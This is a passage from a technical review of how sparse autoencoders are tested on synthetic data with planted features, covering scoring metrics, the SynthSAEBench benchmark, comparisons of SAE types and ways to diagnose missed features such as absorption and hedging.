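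A latent that has never fired still has a decoder vector, so it can count as recovering a feature if that vector happens to point the right way. The safest approach is to set the similarities of these dead latents to zero before matching and keep the original divisor. A dead latent has zero recall and undefined precision, and the tester should count its F1 as zero instead of dropping it from the average.

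Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on how many inputs are checked, so the number of dead latents is hard to interpret without the number of inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many apparently dead latents in their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did fire occasionally, but much less often than the check allowed for.

### Agreement between runs when the truth is missing

Testers can't compute any of these scores for language models, so Song and colleagues propose comparing SAEs with each other. They train the same SAE several times from different random starting points and compute the MCC between pairs of the resulting dictionaries. They call this pairwise MCC (PW-MCC). Conjecture used an early version of this idea when it compared dictionaries of different widths.

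To check whether agreement can stand in for correctness, Song and colleagues measured both on planted features:

- With 16 latents for 16 features, agreement between TopK SAEs rose along with the true MCC during training and ended at a similar value.
- With 160 latents for 80 features, the true MCC was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77.
- With 80 latents for 800 features, the true MCC was 0.75 and agreement 0.60.

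Agreement was lower than the true score in both mismatched cases, and the paper describes it as a practical lower bound. Song and colleagues attribute the gap in the wide dictionary to several latents matching each feature about equally well, so that different runs settle on different ones. The two scores also cover different latents, since the true MCC uses only the best 80 and PW-MCC pairs all 160.

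The narrow dictionary's scores are less impressive than they look. The data had 20 dimensions, so 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against the 800 features, and two unrelated random dictionaries of 80 directions each would agree at roughly 0.5.

Agreement was also higher for common features. When Song and colleagues made some groups of features more common than others, a group that appeared twice as often got about 2.6 times as many of the SAE's latents. They found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matched latents in another run, while the most active ones reached 0.96.

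Overall, TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an agreement score of about 0.80. Song and colleagues had chosen the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so this is close to a best case. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, also appeared in a run with a different starting point. They also found TopK SAEs less stable than L1 SAEs at the same sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK among the most stable. The studies used different models, widths and ways of counting, and Paulo and Belrose did not select settings for agreement as Song and colleagues did, so it's hard to say which difference matters most.

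High agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is correct, since every run can learn the same "red triangle" latent. Principal component analysis, an extreme case, gives the same directions every time on the same data (apart from ties), but they are always perpendicular, so it can't recover features in superposition. Song and colleagues found that latents with similar directions in two runs also got similar descriptions from a language model, but a mistaken latent that both runs had learned would also pass this check.

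Low agreement is more informative, though it sometimes has a harmless explanation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. The unstable ones had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. In synthetic data, however, the paper showed that SAEs can reliably find the small subspace that a group of features occupies while dividing it into latents differently each time. For example, one run might learn two perpendicular directions in a plane, and another the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each direction's best match in the other run would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, even though both runs found the same plane. MCC would treat this as poor agreement, so features that really are planes or circles need separate scores.

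So checking whether runs agree is useful mainly for ruling dictionaries out. If two runs of the right width disagree, at least one has failed to find the individual features, but even when runs agree, a tester still needs separate evidence that they are right.

### What to report

For a test with planted features, a short set of results covers most of the faults described above:

- the number of dimensions, features and latents, and the L0 of both the features and the latents
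- MCC, with the score of a random dictionary of the same width
- the share of features recovered at a cosine of 0.9, split by how common the features are
- the latent-side mean and uniqueness, or, if the dictionary is too wide, the latent-side mean and the number of surplus latents
- precision and recall separately as well as F1, with the firing threshold and the method of matching
- the number of dead latents and the number of inputs used to count them
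- explained variance, for comparison with the scores for recovery
- the spread of each score over several training runs, and the agreement between those runs

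## Making synthetic features resemble those of a language model

To generate synthetic data, an experimenter has to decide how many features there are, how often and how strongly each one is active, which features occur together, and how their directions relate. Early tests mostly used the simplest option for each decision. More realistic options now exist for most of them, but researchers know too little about the features of language models to choose the exact settings.

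SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, replaces most of the simple options at once. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average input has 34 active features. The dataset arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees of related features, and the other 5,504 stand alone. Each tree has a root and three levels below it, with four children per parent, for a total of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million samples, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

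The table compares it with two simpler datasets.

| | Conjecture, 2022 | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 512 | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 | 768 |
| L0 of the features | 5 | 20 | 34 |
| Typical interference | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Firing probabilities | Exponential decay | Equal, or from 6.3% down to 0.0003% | From 40% down to 0.05% |
| Strengths | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Log-normal, around 1 | Normal, around 4 to 5, with negatives set to 0 |
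| Features that occur together | Only through related probabilities | None | Correlations and trees |
| SAE width | 512 at first | 3,200 | 4,096 |

If features have random directions and equal strengths, the typical interference is about √(L0/D) times the strength of one feature, where D is the number of dimensions. By this measure, SynthSAEBench is easier than Korznikov and colleagues' data even though its features have much more structure, so a more realistic dataset isn't necessarily harder.

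### Number of features and overlap

Nobody knows how many features a language model has. *Representational Capacity* (2026) estimates that Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, has room for about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions. This is an upper limit, and the model may use far fewer. The estimate also uses the model's token embeddings to set how much the directions can overlap, and the right limit for features may be higher or lower.

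Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited SynthSAEBench to 16,384 features for speed. Generating 100 million samples takes about 5 minutes at that size and 4 hours with a million features. They tried to match the overlap between a large model's features rather than the number of features. They measure overlap as each feature's highest absolute cosine similarity to any other feature, averaged over all features. SynthSAEBench has an overlap of about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. A small dataset can match a large model's overlap because overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features.

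The feature directions are random, except that a short optimisation pushes them apart, which makes little difference in 768 dimensions. Matching the closest neighbours doesn't match the total interference, which also depends on how many features are active at once. That number is another unknown for language models.

### Firing probabilities

The simple default for synthetic data is to make all features equally common. Word frequencies, however, are very uneven. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) describes Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency in almost any language is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank. If features behave like words, a few are very common and most are rare.

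When Korznikov and colleagues gave their synthetic features unequal frequencies instead of equal ones, the share of features that their TopK SAE recovered fell from 99.9% to 43%. The share recovered by each of the three other types of SAE rose from almost nothing to between 7% and 9%, because these SAEs now found the most common features.

SynthSAEBench makes the probability of feature i proportional to 1/√i, scaled to run from 40% to 0.05%. This is flatter than Zipf's law for words. A steeper curve would need other changes too, because with probabilities of 40%/i, only about four features would be active on an average input.

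SynthSAEBench also lacks very rare features. Its rarest are active about 500 times per million inputs, so each appears about 100,000 times in an SAE's training. In Pythia-160M, the latents that Song and colleagues found least reproducible fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens. SynthSAEBench can't show how well an SAE learns features that rare.

Language models also seem to have features that are active much of the time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many latents that activate very often reflect real structure in the model, although researchers had suspected that such latents were training artefacts. When the team removed the directions these latents covered and retrained the SAE, fewer such latents appeared. The latents also tended to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as they would if each pair represented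 one quantity that could be positive or negative. SynthSAEBench has some very common features, but their strengths are never negative.

### Strengths

Toy datasets often give every active feature a strength of 1. In SynthSAEBench, the mean strength falls from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest, and each feature has its own standard deviation, typically around 0.5. The resulting activation vectors have an average length of 28, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160M. Many weak features or a few strong ones could give the same length, so the match doesn't show that individual features have realistic strengths. There is also no direct evidence for how much a real feature's strength varies.

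### Correlated firings

The simple default is to switch each feature on or off independently. SynthSAEBench instead uses a Gaussian copula, which correlates the features without changing each one's probability of being on.

For every input, the generator draws one number gᵢ per feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the numbers for different features can be correlated. Feature i is active if gᵢ exceeds the threshold

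τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the feature's firing probability and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a probability of 10% has a threshold of 1.28, because a normal draw exceeds 1.28 on 10% of occasions. If two such features have independent draws, both are active on 1% of inputs. If their draws have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 3.2%, while each feature is still active on 10%.

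A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would need about 134 million separate entries. The generator uses a low-rank matrix instead:

Σ = FFᵀ + diag(δ)

The 25 columns of F can be thought of as hidden topics. Row i holds feature i's topic weights, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. On each input, every topic gets a random value, and gᵢ is the weighted sum of these values plus noise specific to feature i. This noise has variance δᵢ = 1 − Σₖ Fᵢₖ², which keeps the total variance of gᵢ at 1. Two features are correlated to the extent that their topic weights are similar.

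These correlations are weak. With 25 topics and weights of about 0.1, the correlation between two features' draws is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. For two features that are each active on 10% of inputs, a correlation of 0.05 between their draws raises the share of inputs on which both are active from 1% to 1.16%.

The low-rank form has some support from real text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that a few patterns account for much of how words occur together. But those patterns have meanings, such as the seasons, whereas the topics in SynthSAEBench are random.

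### Hierarchy and mutual exclusion

In SynthSAEBench, a child feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time.

These rules switch off many features, so the generator first raises the children's probabilities to compensate. For example, "animal" might be intended to be active on 20% of inputs, and its two children, "dog" and "bird", on 5% and 3%.

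1. If the generator drew "dog" at 5% independently of "animal", the parent rule would leave it active on only 5% × 20% = 1% of inputs. Dividing by the parent's probability fixes this. "Dog" gets 5%/20% = 25%, and "bird" gets 15%.
2. When both children come up, the generator keeps one at random. To make up for these losses, it multiplies each child's probability by 1 plus the other's probability from step 1. "Dog" gets 25% × 1.15 = 28.75%, and "bird" gets 15% × 1.25 = 18.75%.
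3. The thresholds for "animal", "dog" and "bird" are then 0.84, 0.56 and 0.89. If their draws on one input are 1.10, 0.70 and 0.20, "animal" and "dog" are active. If the draw for "animal" were 0.50, all three would be off.
4. The child's strength follows the parent's. If "animal" has a mean strength of 5 and comes out at 6 on this input, the generator multiplies the strength of "dog" by 6/5.

With independent draws, "dog" is active on 5.2% of inputs and "bird" on 3.2%. Both are slightly too common because step 2 compensates as if a child became inactive in every clash, when it stays active in half of them.

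A bigger problem is that some of the target frequencies are impossible. Children that exclude each other can't together be active more often than their parent. SynthSAEBench fills its trees level by level, from the most common feature to the rarest, so a child is typically about four times further down the list than its parent. If the probability of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/√i, the child is about half as common as its parent. Together, four such children would need to be active on twice as many inputs as their parent. Many features in the trees must therefore be active less often than the settings specify, so a tester should measure the actual rates before sorting results by frequency.

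This way of filling the trees also puts the 10,880 most common features in them. An SAE with 4,096 latents is likely to learn mainly common features, so the benchmark can't easily show how the SAE would handle common features that aren't in a tree.

### Directions that reflect meaning

In SynthSAEBench, the directions of "dog" and "animal" are unrelated. Trained networks seem to arrange related features differently. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a Wikipedia passage. The words were the known features, and the network learned their directions.

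When the network had 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but came back when training penalised large weights, as language-model training usually does. Prieto and colleagues attribute the clusters to correlations between words. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, overlap between their directions can help the network, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other.

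SynthSAEBench gives features random directions, so features that occur together are no more likely than others to point in similar directions. Features that do both are presumably harder to separate, so the benchmark may be too easy in this respect.

### Dictionary width

Many tests use an SAE with exactly as many latents as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead recommend a quarter as many, because even very wide SAEs trained on language models seem to miss features.

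*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a narrow dictionary can mix related features in one latent, which the paper calls feature hedging. The researchers trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature was active only alongside the first, on a fifth of the inputs where the first was active, the latent mixed the two. Its cosine similarity to the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. This mixing lowers the average reconstruction error because the SAE has no other latent for the second feature. When the second feature tended to be absent if the first was present, the latent included a negative component of the second.

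An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. A test with correlated features can therefore miss the problem if the dictionary has as many latents as there are features. Strict hierarchies still cause errors at this width, because a general latent can fail to fire on inputs where a more specific one fires (feature absorption).

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to existing SAEs and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that now had their own latents, they should change along the new latents' directions. The old latents changed in this way more than chance would predict at every width up to 65,536, and most strongly in narrow SAEs. This supports the choice of a narrow dictionary, though it can't show that a quarter is the right ratio.

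*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a sharp change when a dictionary is even slightly too small. The result applies to dictionaries that reconstruct every input exactly, on data that covers the combinations of features well enough. If the true dictionary needs at most K features for any input, a dictionary with one direction fewer must use at least 2K for some input. SAEs don't reconstruct exactly, so they can avoid this increase by reconstructing with more error or by learning mixtures.

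The effect of width also depends on the firing probabilities. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 80 to 10,000 latents on data with 50,000 clusters of unequal frequency. As the dictionaries got wider, different runs agreed on more of the moderately common clusters. A ratio of latents to features is therefore not very informative unless the tester also reports how common the features are.

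### Constant offset

Many toy datasets have no constant offset b. SynthSAEBench adds one with a length of 0.5, which is small compared with the activation vectors' average length of 28. SynthSAEBench has no single dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan found in language models.

The SAE's decoder bias won't necessarily match the planted offset. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with two independent features, the bias learned the average contribution of the feature that had no latent, so it pointed along that feature with a length equal to the feature's firing probability. In SynthSAEBench, the average contribution of the 12,288 least common features has a length of roughly 0.35, so an SAE that leaves them out could learn a bias quite different from the planted one.

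### Which settings change the ranking

On the standard dataset, Matryoshka SAEs have the best MCC and F1, and matching pursuit SAEs have the highest explained variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed several settings to test whether these results held.

| Setting | Values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 to 1,536 | With fewer dimensions, explained variance rose for matching pursuit and fell for the other types |
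| Correlation scale (size of the topic weights) | 0 to 0.25 | Same ranking; F1 fell slightly as correlations grew |
| Number of topics | 1 to 100 | Almost no effect |
| Firing probabilities | All multiplied by the same factor | Same ranking |
| Trees | Two children per parent, six levels below the root | Same ranking |
| Standard deviation of strengths | 0.5 to 10 | L1 SAEs had the best MCC at high values |

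In the test with fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's MCC and F1 fell as its explained variance rose. It was using accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the input.

The spread of strengths was the only setting that changed which SAE had the best MCC. As the spread grew, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE. Occasional very strong activations make a feature's direction easier to find, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why the L1 penalty does so well here. Part of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the draws are negative and become zero. The paper's definition still counts the feature as active on those inputs, although a zero activation leaves no trace in the data.

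The correlation test covers a narrower range than it seems to. The generator shrinks all the topic weights if any feature's own noise would get too small. With 25 topics and 16,384 features, this starts at a scale of about 0.125, and the typical correlation never gets much above 0.08. The unchanged ranking is therefore weak evidence that the ranking would hold for strongly correlated features.

None of these tests removed the trees altogether. Doing so would have been informative, because Matryoshka SAEs are designed for general and specific features and did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' data, which has no hierarchy. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last there too, with TopK first. The two studies used different training code and scores. They probably also used different widths, because Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE reached an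 average similarity of 0.83 to the true features, which is impossible with 4,096 latents if the average covers all 16,384 features. So SAE settings may affect the ranking as much as the data does.

The settings can also affect conclusions about other benchmarks. Chanin used variants of SynthSAEBench to check spurious correlation removal, a language-model benchmark that tests whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. When feature strengths varied more, spurious correlation removal ranked the trained SAEs in nearly the same order as MCC, with a rank correlation of 0.90. When features were active 1.5 times as often, the correlation was −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so changes in the rank of a few SAEs could account for much of the difference.

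### What remains guesswork

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, the amount of overlap, the strength of correlations or the degree of hierarchy, because nobody knows the true values for a language model. They also leave out features that aren't single directions, and any structure in the directions beyond overlap. Real networks may have other properties that nobody has thought to include.

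The main evidence that the settings are reasonable is indirect. Several types of SAE compare with each other on SynthSAEBench much as they do on language-model benchmarks. But most of the altered datasets gave the same ranking, so a match with language models can't show which settings are right. Before claiming that one type of SAE is better than another, a tester would be safer repeating the comparison under several settings, including a wide spread of strengths and a version without trees.

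## What current dictionaries recover on synthetic data

Two studies from early 2026 tested current types of SAE on thousands of planted features and found different types to be best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best on SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues used data with more interference and found that TopK SAEs did best, while the other three types, including Matryoshka, missed nearly all the features.

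### Five types of SAE on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, all with 4,096 latents. They trained each type at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value. The L0 of an L1 or JumpReLU SAE depends on its sparsity penalty, so a controller adjusted the penalty during training to reach the target L0. For most types, the five runs gave such similar results that the spread doesn't show on the plots.

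Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, and the best MCC, 0.78, even though they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed it best but had poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs came in between, with almost identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25.

Matryoshka SAEs did worse at the lowest L0, where many of their latents died. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had given them an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents in each nested subset on that subset's error. The loss reduced the number of dead latents but didn't eliminate them.

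For every type of dictionary, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Some of the loss in precision is unavoidable because an average input has only 34 active features. If 45 latents fire and each tracks a different feature, at least 24% of the firings are false. The best L0 is probably below 34, because a dictionary with 4,096 latents is too small to track most of the 16,384 features, and the features it misses account for some of the 34.

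Logistic probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, had an average precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.974. The features were therefore easy to read from the activations, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the gap between the SAEs' F1 of 0.88 and the probes' 0.974 reflected a limitation of current SAE designs.

### Closing the gap with the probes

That gap soon closed, at least on this benchmark. In a March 2026 post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin described asking Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the scores. Within about two days, and with occasional hints, Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84.

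The new SAE was a modified Matryoshka SAE. Its training started with a high L0 and gradually lowered it, and it sorted the latents by how often they fired before forming the nested subsets. It also encoded each input in two steps:

1. The encoder chooses latents as usual and reconstructs the input.
2. It then processes whatever the reconstruction missed, adds 0.3 times the result to the latents' original scores, and chooses again.

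Repeating the second step more than three times made the latents track the features less well, while explained variance went up.

A commenter on the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, also found by Claude agents. The method checks whether each active latent contributes to the reconstruction and switches off those that don't, which removes about a third of them. The F1 is higher than the probes', so the probes don't set an upper limit. The two scores are also averaged differently, over latents for the SAE and over features for the probes.

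The highest MCC achievable in practice here is below 1. In the comments, Chanin described giving a decoder with 4,096 latents the true activations, so that it only had to learn the directions, and it reached an MCC of about 0.87. Feature hedging, the mixing that occurs in narrow dictionaries, probably explains the shortfall. An MCC of 0.84 is therefore close to what this training objective allows at this width.

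It is too early to treat the modified SAE as better in general. Claude chose the changes by their scores on a single synthetic dataset, and Chanin suspected that they were partly overfitted to it. On language models, the two-step encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and the results at gentler settings were too noisy to judge.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

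Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as the model has dimensions. The table gives the share of features each type of SAE recovered at their threshold of 0.8.

The last two columns give the feature-side means of the same four types on SynthSAEBench.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies | Feature-side mean on SynthSAEBench, L0 = 20 | Same, L0 = 100 |
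|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

When feature frequencies were long-tailed, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. These frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the share of features recovered gives a rough frequency cutoff. If an SAE found features strictly from most to least common, it would reach features active on one input in 1,100 by recovering 43% of them, but only those active on about 3% of inputs by recovering 7–9%.

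These cutoffs also fit the results with equal frequencies, where every feature was active on 0.6% of inputs. That is well above the cutoff for TopK and well below the one for the other types. The match may be a coincidence, and the cutoffs don't apply to all data. On SynthSAEBench, the average input has only 34 active features, so at most 1,133 features can be active on 3% of inputs or more. SAEs with 4,096 latents and an MCC above 0.75 must therefore have learned many rarer ones.

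Rare features are easy to miss because the training loss is an average over inputs. The rarest features in the long-tailed data were active about once in 300,000 inputs, so learning one barely reduces the average error. A latent can usually reduce it more by helping to reconstruct common features, even if it matches none of them. SynthSAEBench gives less direct evidence. When using it to check other benchmarks, Chanin assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features.

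### Good reconstruction without the features

In the long-tailed test, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others. An SAE can miss over 90% of the features and still do this well partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the feature activity in the data.

The most common 43% of features account for almost 99% of the activity, so missing features can't explain much of the TopK SAE's remaining error. Most of it probably comes from imprecise directions, which a threshold of 0.8 allows, or from activating the wrong latents.

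Reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a toy model that represented 22 features well, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity was at least 0.9. Raising k from 4 to 13 cut the reconstruction error by a factor of 34, but the share of features recovered fell from 100% to 11%.

Reconstruction still gives some indication of recovery. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20, the types that reconstructed the data better also recovered the features better. Reconstruction is a less reliable guide when the SAEs have different L0 values. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 and a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 both explained about 89% of the variance, but their feature-side means were 0.64 and 0.49.

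### Why the two studies look so different

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's MCC covers only the 4,096 features paired with a latent, while Korznikov and colleagues count all the features. Suppose a dictionary with 4,096 latents has an MCC of 0.78 on SynthSAEBench, and its similarity to the other 12,288 features is no better than chance, at about 0.14. Its feature-side mean is then

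0.25 × 0.78 + 0.75 × 0.14 ≈ 0.30

This is almost the same as the 0.31 that Korznikov and colleagues reported for Matryoshka, so the same dictionary can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. But the choice of measure can't fully explain their result, because they probably used wider dictionaries, as the TopK SAE's 0.83 suggests, and a wider Matryoshka SAE ought to score well above 0.31.

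Scoring also can't explain why three types of SAE found almost nothing in the 100-dimensional data, where the dictionaries had one latent per feature. That data is much harder. A rough guide comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. If k of m features are active, recovering them takes on the order of

k ln(m/k)

dimensions. The reason is that there are at least (m/k)ᵏ ways to choose the active features, so identifying the right set takes at least k ln(m/k) units of information, and each dimension supplies a limited amount.

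| Data | Dimensions | Active features (k) | Features (m) | k ln(m/k) | Dimensions ÷ k ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 256 | 5 | 512 | 23 | 11 |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 34 | 16,384 | 210 | 3.7 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | 101 | 1.0 |

This is only a heuristic. The true requirement is k ln(m/k) times an unknown constant, which depends on the method and the accuracy required. The formula also assumes known directions, whereas an SAE has to learn them. Having 100 dimensions when the formula gives 101 therefore doesn't show that recovery is impossible, and TopK's 99.9% shows that the directions could be found. The comparison does suggest that Korznikov and colleagues' data leaves far less room for error than SynthSAEBench.

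It also suggests that matching the number of features per dimension doesn't make a small test as hard as a large one. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, again 32 per dimension. At an L0 of 160, the formula gives 981, less than half the dimensions available. (This treats the SAE's width and L0 as if they were the model's true numbers, which nobody knows.)

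The formula does not account for how many training examples an SAE gets of each feature. When frequencies are unequal, k ln(m/k) becomes Σ pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active. This sum is about 77 for the long-tailed data, so by this measure its features should be easier to recover than those in the equal-frequency data. But TopK recovered less than half as many features from the long-tailed data.

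Training details probably matter too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the JumpReLU settings to suit synthetic data, and their auxiliary loss improved the Matryoshka SAEs. If Korznikov and colleagues used standard settings, that could explain some of the gap. It is still unclear whether Matryoshka or TopK SAEs perform better, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test a plain TopK SAE.

### Why TopK did so well

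Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input. BatchTopK limits only the average across inputs, which they say gives training more room to settle on a different way of representing the data.

This is plausible but surprising, because the strict limit doesn't fit the data. The number of active features averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and it is exactly 20 on only about 9% of inputs. The post *BatchTopK* introduced the method of that name for a similar reason, saying that forcing every input to use the same number of latents was probably suboptimal.

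Korznikov and colleagues did not test their explanation separately, but the toy-model results in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* offer some indirect support. At an L0 of about 4, TopK recovered all 22 features in every run, while L1 SAEs recovered 77% on average. TopK's recovery then dropped quickly as k rose, as one would expect if a looser limit admits more wrong solutions. But L1 SAEs also differ from TopK SAEs in other ways, including the shrinkage of their activations, and the study didn't include BatchTopK. On SynthSAEBench, TopK's feature-side mean instead rose from 0.64 to 0.83 as k went from 20 to 100.

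Korznikov and colleagues also doubt that the advantage extends to language models. They found that TopK SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B did little better than versions with partly random weights, and concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simple synthetic data. That conclusion seems too strong, because they compared the SAEs on benchmarks that they consider inadequate for determining whether an SAE has learned real features, and because TopK also came first on SynthSAEBench, which is far more complex.

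A more direct test would apply the limit to groups of inputs, increasing the group size from one input (TopK) to a whole batch (BatchTopK) and holding everything else fixed. If the explanation is right, recovery should fall as the groups grow. A tester could also start a BatchTopK SAE from the TopK solution. If it stayed there, BatchTopK's problem would be finding the right directions, and if it drifted away, the objective would be favouring the wrong ones.

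## Finding out why a planted feature was missed

A low recovery score doesn't show why a feature was missed. SynthSAEBench combines overlap, correlations, trees, unequal frequencies and a narrow dictionary, so a feature can be missed for several reasons at once. A tester can isolate the cause by starting with a small dataset on which the SAE recovers every feature, then changing one property of the data or the dictionary at a time.

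Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used a baseline of this kind with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1. The features fire independently, the first on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. An L1 SAE with four latents learned all four perfectly.

After each change, the tester computes a matrix of cosine similarities between the latents' decoder vectors and the planted features, with one row per latent and one column per feature. The matrix should keep the signs, which MCC discards. Each latent adds its decoder vector to the reconstruction, and its encoder vector (its row of W_enc) determines when it fires. Either vector can be wrong while the other is right, so a second matrix for the encoder vectors is also worth computing.

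Another check is to start training from the correct dictionary. If the SAE drifts away from it, the loss is lower for a wrong dictionary, and longer training won't help. If the SAE stays there, the problem is probably that training doesn't find the correct dictionary from a random start.

The table lists the signs of five causes, for perpendicular features of equal strength.

| Cause | Decoder cosines | Further sign | Control |
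|---|---|---|---|
| Two features often occur together | A latent has 0.71 with each, and both also have their own latents | Their own latents are silent when both features are active | Stop them occurring together |
| One feature implies another | The specific feature's latent has 0.71 with both | The general feature's latent misses the specific cases | Make the two independent |
| Too few latents | Small entries for correlated features that have no latent | The encoder has the same entries | Add latents |
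| L0 too low | Small entries in nearly every row | Their signs match the correlations | Raise L0 |
| Large constant offset | Many rows near chance level | Those latents are dead before training starts | Subtract the mean |

### Features that often occur together

In the red triangle example, a latent for the pair cut the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. Such a latent can also cause the SAE to miss an unrelated feature.

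Suppose there is a third feature, "striped", and the SAE has only three latents. It can learn all three features, or it can learn "red", "triangle" and the pair, and ignore stripes. If the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of activations, the pair latent saves about 0.056 on each red triangle. Ignoring stripes costs about 0.90 each time they appear. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss once red triangles are more than about 16 times as common as stripes. (These figures allow for the shrinkage that the penalty causes.)

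An ordinary encoder can implement this dictionary. The first latent computes red minus triangle, the second computes triangle minus red, and the pair latent computes red plus triangle minus a threshold. After the ReLU, exactly one of the three is active on any object that is red, triangular or both.

The tester should look beyond the missing feature's own column, since the cause may be two common features elsewhere in the matrix. Varying the strengths of those two features independently is another useful control, because a single latent for the pair fits exactly only when the strengths have a fixed ratio. However, an SAE with many spare latents could learn several pair latents for different ratios.

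Penalising latents for having similar directions might help, since the pair latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both of its neighbours. But the penalty would also push apart latents whose true features overlap, as those for related words did in Prieto and colleagues' networks. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so learning the pair helps it mainly when inputs have more active features than its k latents can cover.

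### A feature that implies another

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues next changed one thing in their baseline. The second feature still fired on 5% of inputs, but now only when the first was active. In the same way, every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word starting with S. The SAE still had one latent per feature, but two of the four latents changed:

- The parent's latent kept the right decoder vector, but its encoder vector became parent minus child, so it no longer fired when the child was active.
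- The child's latent fired on the right inputs, but its decoder vector became parent plus child.

This is feature absorption. The other two features, which were still independent, kept their correct latents.

The scores show a different error in each latent. The child's latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but its cosine with its feature is only 0.71. The parent's latent has a cosine of 1 with its feature, but it doesn't fire when the child is also active, which is the case for 20% of the parent's inputs, so its recall is 0.80. MCC over all four features is still 0.93.

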